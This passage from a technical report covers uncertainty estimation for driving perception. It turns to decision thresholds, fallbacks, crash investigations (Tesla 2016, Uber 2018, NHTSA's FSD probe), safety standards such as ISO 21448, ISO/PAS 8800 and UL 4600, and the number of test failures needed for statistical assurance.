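*U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026), the largest of these comparisons, gives little reason to expect one method to be best everywhere. Smith and Ferrie tested dropout, test-time augmentation, earlier video frames and combinations of them, for a total of 39 configurations including the plain network. They used Mask2Former with three image encoders, on Cityscapes and on VIPER, a set of simulated driving scenes, and repeated the experiments with three random seeds. The tests covered semantic segmentation and panoptic segmentation, which also separates individual objects, such as two cars side by side.

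The sampling methods ranged from about 100% worse to about 75% better than the plain network's best result. Changing only the dataset or the encoder changed the benefit considerably. Sampling often improved calibration, and combining methods helped most there, but the plain network was best for finding badly segmented images in the panoptic task. For semantic segmentation, test-time augmentation alone was a good and simple option, as Kahl and colleagues had also found.

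One method aligns the predictions from earlier frames with the current frame by optical flow and treats them like dropout passes. It got excellent results in one test of detecting unfamiliar objects, but the test favoured it. The experimenters had added the objects only to the current frame, so the earlier frames showed an empty road and the predictions were bound to disagree strongly. On a real road, a lost cushion would usually be visible in the earlier frames too, and the network could mislabel it the same way each time.

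Smith and Ferrie did not test deep ensembles, so their results do not weaken the 2019 case for them. They suggest first deploying a plain network where errors are not critical, and adding sampling only if tests under realistic conditions show a gain. For a team with a fixed time budget, the same tests should include options from the other studies that need less computation, such as a learned variance for depth. The tests should run on the vehicle's own hardware, because times measured on a data-centre card are a poor guide to the delay in a car.

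## From uncertainty to a safe action and a safety case

An uncertainty estimate makes a vehicle safer only if it changes what the vehicle does in time. The planner has to receive the estimate and act on it without constant false alarms, and the vehicle needs a safe alternative to driving on. Simulated driving gives some support for the idea. Records of real crashes show how these steps fail, though none of them shows a Bayesian network in use.

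### Passing uncertainty to the driving decision

Most driving software is a chain of components. Perception finds the road and the objects on it, prediction estimates where the objects will go, and a decision component chooses the steering and braking. In 2017, *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, by McAllister, Gal, Kendall, Cipolla and colleagues, proposed that every component should accept probabilities from the one before it and output probabilities instead of a single answer.

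Their example is an oncoming car that is about to turn across the vehicle's path. Perception detects the car but misses its indicator, and gives only a 30% probability that it is in the turning lane, which it is. Suppose cars in that lane turn 80% of the time and cars in other lanes turn 0.05% of the time. If perception passes on only the likelier answer, "not in the turning lane", prediction puts the chance of a turn at 0.05%. If perception makes the same error but passes on the 30%, the chance is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.0005, or 24%, and the vehicle has a good reason to slow down.

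For the last step, McAllister and colleagues recommend Bayesian decision theory, which weights the possible outcomes of each action by their probabilities and picks the action with the best average outcome. The vehicle can also choose actions that reduce its uncertainty, such as moving to get a better view. The probability of a collision can't be the only consideration, since a vehicle that minimised only that would never move.

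The paper illustrates the intersection case with a drawing and contains no driving experiment. As far as its authors knew, prediction from uncertain inputs was unexplored, and passing on a set of samples, the natural output of Monte Carlo dropout, was hard to do in real time. One of the paper's suggestions is a map of occupied space in which each object counts in proportion to the probability that it exists. If an object has a 40% chance of being real and, if real, a 25% chance of standing in a particular square metre, it adds 10% to the occupancy of that square metre. The predicted occupancy spreads quickly. Predictions 3 to 10 seconds ahead could give every part of the road some chance of being occupied, because they ignore how other drivers react to the vehicle. The paper therefore also suggests predicting the traffic and choosing the vehicle's own action together.

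McAllister and colleagues object that the uncertainties from ensembles can't necessarily be combined along the chain in a meaningful way. This is a weak reason to prefer dropout, because each ensemble member produces a complete version of the scene, just as each dropout pass does, and prediction can run on either. Ensembles also tended to produce better versions in the comparisons on depth and segmentation.

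### A threshold and its costs

The simplest way to act on uncertainty is a threshold. Let p be the probability that something blocks the road, A the cost of slowing down for nothing, and C the cost of hitting an obstacle. Driving on has an average cost of pC, so if slowing down reliably prevents the crash, it is the better choice whenever

p > A / C.

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a needless slowdown, the vehicle should slow down whenever the probability of a crash exceeds 0.1%. Emergency braking is worse than a gentle slowdown because the car behind may run into the vehicle. If it is 50 times as bad, its threshold is 5%. The vehicle should therefore slow gently at low probabilities and brake hard only at higher ones.

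A threshold as low as 0.1% depends on the calibration of very small probabilities. If a network predicts a 0.05% chance of an obstacle in places where there is one 0.5% of the time, the vehicle drives on even though the real risk is five times the threshold. Dropout variance can't be treated as a probability until a team has measured, on labelled drives, how often dangerous mistakes occur at each level of variance.

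False alarms limit how low the threshold can go. At 10 frames a second, a camera takes 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds. One false alarm in ten hours would require a rate of one in 360,000 frames. Benchmarks for unfamiliar objects report a rate per pixel, which doesn't convert directly to a rate per frame. A few hundred wrongly flagged pixels do little harm if they are scattered over the road, but look like an obstacle if they form one patch.

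### Smoothing and correlated errors

Requiring an alarm to last for several frames removes isolated errors. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row would be 0.001³ per frame, or about once in 28,000 hours of driving.

But false alarms are not independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. Suppose that after one false alarm the next frame has a 90% chance of another, as it might with a wet patch of road or a smear on the lens. The 36 false frames an hour then come in 3.6 runs averaging ten frames each. Of these runs, 81% last at least three frames, which leaves 2.9 false alarms an hour. The three-frame rule therefore removes only about a fifth of the runs, and the calculation that assumed independence underestimated the false alarm rate by a factor of about 80,000.

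Missed obstacles persist in the same way. If a network labels a cushion as road in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A tracker that treats frames as independent makes this worse. If each frame gives odds of 3 to 1 for "nothing there", the tracker multiplies them and reaches 243 to 1 after five frames, although the same glare may affect all five. More dropout passes don't help either, since they all process the same image.

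Smoothing also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds while it waits for the third frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time. The team can set the delay by testing on whole recorded drives and counting runs of alarms instead of individual frames.

### What the vehicle can fall back to

A warning is useful only if the vehicle can do something safer than carry on. The right response depends on which estimate is uncertain.

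| Uncertain estimate | Possible response | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Track movement from wheel and inertial sensors, and slow down | A short interruption, since the tracking error grows |
| Class of an object | Plan as if it were a pedestrian | Few enough false objects for traffic to keep moving |
| Depth | Plan with the near end of the interval, or use radar or laser | A calibrated interval or a working second sensor |
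| Most of the image | Slow down, then stop away from traffic | Enough remaining vision to find a safe place |

Radar and laser scanners make the best fallback for a camera because they fail in different conditions, which is why McAllister and colleagues recommend combining sensors. A second network running on the same camera image is a much poorer fallback because glare affects both networks.

With firm braking of 6 m/s², a car needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h and 64 m from 100 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. In fog that hides everything beyond 50 m, a car at 100 km/h will hit a stationary object even if it becomes uncertain about the object the moment it appears. The car therefore has to respond to uncertainty by slowing down when the fog begins, before any object appears.

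In cars on sale today, the usual fallback is to hand control to a person, which is a weak safeguard when that person has stopped paying attention. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 m during each second of delay.

### Acting on uncertainty in simulation

Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues tested a complete rule of this kind in the CARLA driving simulator in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019). A single network turned a 64 by 48 pixel greyscale camera image directly into a steering angle, so no uncertainty had to be passed between components.

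Averaging the sampled networks' steering would be dangerous here. If an obstacle stands in the middle of the road, half of the samples may steer left and half right, and their average steers straight into it. Michelmore and colleagues instead divided the steering range into steps and chose the most probable one. They measured confidence as the share of sampled networks whose steering falls within a small margin of that choice. In the example, this share would be about one half, which correctly indicates a problem.

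| Confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | Up to 0.45 | Drive on |
| 70% or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| 60% to 70% | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 60% | Any | Brake and tell the operator to take over |

To estimate the share with an error of at most θ with probability 1 − γ, they use n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²) samples, which gives 738 for an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. With ten samples, the standard error near the thresholds is about 15 points, too large to distinguish 70% from 60% reliably. Only the last layers of their network vary between samples, so each extra sample takes little computation.

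The main test placed a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead of the car in conditions unfamiliar to the network. The car never avoided it without the warnings, but stayed safe in 90% ± 5 points of runs with them. In the familiar setting, the car drove safely in every run and never signalled for help, so the warnings did not reduce its autonomy there.

This is encouraging evidence that uncertainty can be turned into an action, but the test was lenient. The researchers set the thresholds after observing how uncertainty changed as cars without the safeguard approached the obstacle. A vehicle on the road would meet situations that nobody had tested. One run in ten still failed, and the 90% success rate was for variational inference with Gaussian weights, not dropout.

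A second experiment measured how often each controller stayed within safe boundaries on a roundabout. All the training data came from clear weather at noon. Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in those conditions. It scored 0.87 over the changed conditions without rain, but only 0.58 with rain included. Across all weathers, variational inference scored 0.91 and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method for sampling the posterior, scored 0.77. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's samples varied so widely that more of its trajectories left the safe area.

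These scores measure the steering and apparently not the warning system, so they don't show whether dropout's uncertainty rose in the rain. They do show that driving well in the training conditions predicts little about driving in other conditions, and that the most faithful posterior need not give the safest steering. Michelmore and colleagues expect that retraining the dropout model in all weathers would restore its perfect score, and they propose using low safety scores to decide which data to collect next.

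### The 2016 Tesla crash

In May 2016 near Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, was steering a Model S at 74 mph (119 km/h) when a lorry crossed the highway in front of it. Kendall and Gal open their paper with this crash, in which the car mistook the white trailer for bright sky. They concluded that assigning high uncertainty to that error would likely have avoided the disaster.

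The official findings support only part of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It found that the automatic braking could not be expected to prevent collisions with crossing traffic, since manufacturers had developed such systems to prevent rear-end crashes. It also noted that the side of a trailer was not a valid target in the data behind the car's vision system.

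The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reached a similar conclusion in its 2017 report. Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and it did not. The board gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the inattention of the car driver, who relied too heavily on the automation. Autopilot's design permitted that inattention. The car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active.

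NHTSA estimated that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. Firm braking from 119 km/h takes about 91 m, so the car could have stopped if it had begun to brake about three seconds before reaching the lorry.

An uncertainty estimate would have helped only if it had been high on the trailer and the car had braked in response, and neither is certain. A network can confidently assign an unfamiliar object to a familiar class, as the tiger labelled as a person shows. A car that brakes only for vehicles it has positively identified would also need a new rule for objects it can't identify, and that rule would cause false alarms. The claim that uncertainty would likely have prevented the crash is therefore a reasonable but untested hypothesis. McAllister and colleagues cite NHTSA's report for their account of the error, but the report's findings concern the limits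 of the braking system and of the driver's attention.

### The 2018 Uber crash

The clearest public record of uncertainty going unused is the NTSB's 2019 report on the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. She was walking her bicycle across a dark road, and a safety operator was behind the wheel. The report reconstructs what the software did.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
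|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (laser scanner) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two paths |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

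The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. The car was about 50 m away 2.6 seconds before impact, and firm braking from 45 mph (72 km/h) would have stopped it in about 33 m. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions and so lost the evidence that she was moving across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

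The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because the system raised too many false alarms, and relied on the operator to intervene in the meantime. A warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, who had been looking at a phone, took the wheel almost at the moment of the collision, and the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

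The alternating labels were a visible sign of uncertainty, but no component acted on it, which is the failure McAllister and colleagues describe. A component that received "40% vehicle, 30% bicycle, 30% other", together with the object's whole track, could have predicted the crossing without first deciding what the object was. A simpler repair, keeping the track when the label changed, would also have worked and requires no Bayesian method. Better uncertainty estimates would not have fixed the one-second delay or the operator's distraction.

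### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is examining whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when its cameras' view is degraded. FSD requires a supervising driver and relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect degraded visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed a preliminary inquiry begun in October 2024 over four crashes. On the same day, 18 March 2026, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis under the same title, covering about 3.2 million vehicles.

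The analysis covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine. The true number may be higher, since gaps in Tesla's data and labelling limited the search, and NHTSA is looking at six more recent incidents.

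"Might have affected" is a weak claim even for those three crashes, and the improved detector would not have changed the other six. A system whose only sensor is blinded also has few fallbacks. It can slow down and call the driver, but a last-moment alert doesn't leave enough time for either.

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which asks for the confidence value that triggers each alert and the counts of true and false positives and negatives from two versions of the detector. It also asks how much time passes between the first sign of an obscured view, the system's recognition of it, the alert and the handover. Other questions ask whether changes that reduced false braking also increased missed hazards, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A team that builds an uncertainty-based warning should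 be able to answer all of these questions about its own system.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on alert thresholds and false braking. According to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, the agency must carry out an engineering analysis before it can pursue a recall. By early December 2026, there had been no recall and NHTSA had not closed the investigation.

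None of these records shows that Tesla or Uber used Monte Carlo dropout or any other Bayesian method, so the crashes are not evidence that such methods work or fail. To prevent crashes like these, a Bayesian method would have to detect an unfamiliar object or a failing camera, pass that information on, and trigger a response in time.

### What the safety standards require

Three standards set out how a manufacturer should argue that a system is safe enough. None prescribes Bayesian networks or any other particular method of estimating uncertainty, so a derivation from variational inference is weak evidence compared with measured results.

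ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by inadequate specification or performance rather than by faults. A typical case is a camera system that can't make out a lorry in low sun. The manufacturer has to identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the system in them, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of. A warning triggered by high uncertainty can reduce the risk in a known condition such as glare, if tests in glare show that it works. Engineers can also use recordings with unusually high uncertainty to find conditions missing from their list. Low uncertainty does not show that the system is safe in unknown scenarios, since a network can be confidently wrong in them.

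ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies to AI components in road vehicles and works alongside ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, an early form of standard that ISO can issue before full agreement. It calls for safety requirements traceable to the AI component, control over dataset quality and coverage, and an argument linking the evidence to the requirements. The requirement "The system flags at least 99% of missed pedestrians within 50 m, in daylight and dry weather" is specific enough to test and to guide which test images the team collects, whereas "The network reports when it is unsure" is too vague.

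UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it doesn't cover a supervised system such as FSD. It requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a defined use, but it sets no pass mark. The manufacturer also has to keep checking the argument's assumptions after the vehicles are on the road. If the case assumes one false alarm in ten hours, the manufacturer has to measure false alarms across the fleet and revise the argument if the rate is higher.

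A safety case for an uncertainty-based warning therefore has several links. Serious perception errors occur at a known rate, the warning catches most of them, and the fallback succeeds when the warning comes. Suppose a serious error occurs once in 1,000 hours, the warning misses 1% of them, and the fallback fails in 5% of the cases that the warning catches. The rate of dangerous outcomes is

0.001 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.00006 per hour,

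or about one in 17,000 hours. A perfect warning would improve this only to one in 20,000 hours, whereas halving the fallback's failures would improve it to one in about 29,000. Here the fallback deserves more attention than the network.

### How many failures a test needs

Even the 1% miss rate in this example takes many recorded failures to demonstrate. Suppose a team collects 300 serious perception failures and the warning catches them all. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The result therefore shows only that the miss rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 3/n when the warning catches all n failures.

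| Miss rate to rule out | Failures needed, no misses | Failures needed, one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 |

These figures are for independent failures, so 300 consecutive frames in which the network overlooks the same pedestrian count as one failure. The failures must also come from the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, so a team that wants the same assurance separately in night, rain, fog and low sun needs 300 failures from each.

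The team has to find the failures without using the warning. If engineers look only at the frames that the warning flagged, they will never see the failures it missed, and the catch rate will appear perfect. A laser scanner on the test vehicles can reveal obstacles that the camera network missed, and people can label a random sample of the remaining frames.

Serious failures are rare in a good system, so they are slow to collect. If one occurs every 1,000 hours, collecting 300 takes 300,000 hours of driving, or about a year for 100 vehicles that each drive eight hours a day. Simulation and staged hazards are much faster, but then the team also has to show that the warning responds to them as it does to real ones. Detectors that had done well on SegmentMeIfYouCan did much worse on ISSU, which is a reason not to assume this.

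The same arithmetic applies to false alarms and to crashes. Showing at 95% confidence that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in ten hours takes about 30 hours of operation without one. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a fatality rate no worse than that of American drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Nobody can drive that far after every software update. Retraining changes both the network's errors and its uncertainty about them, so evidence for the old version applies to the new one only as far as the team can show that both behave the same way.
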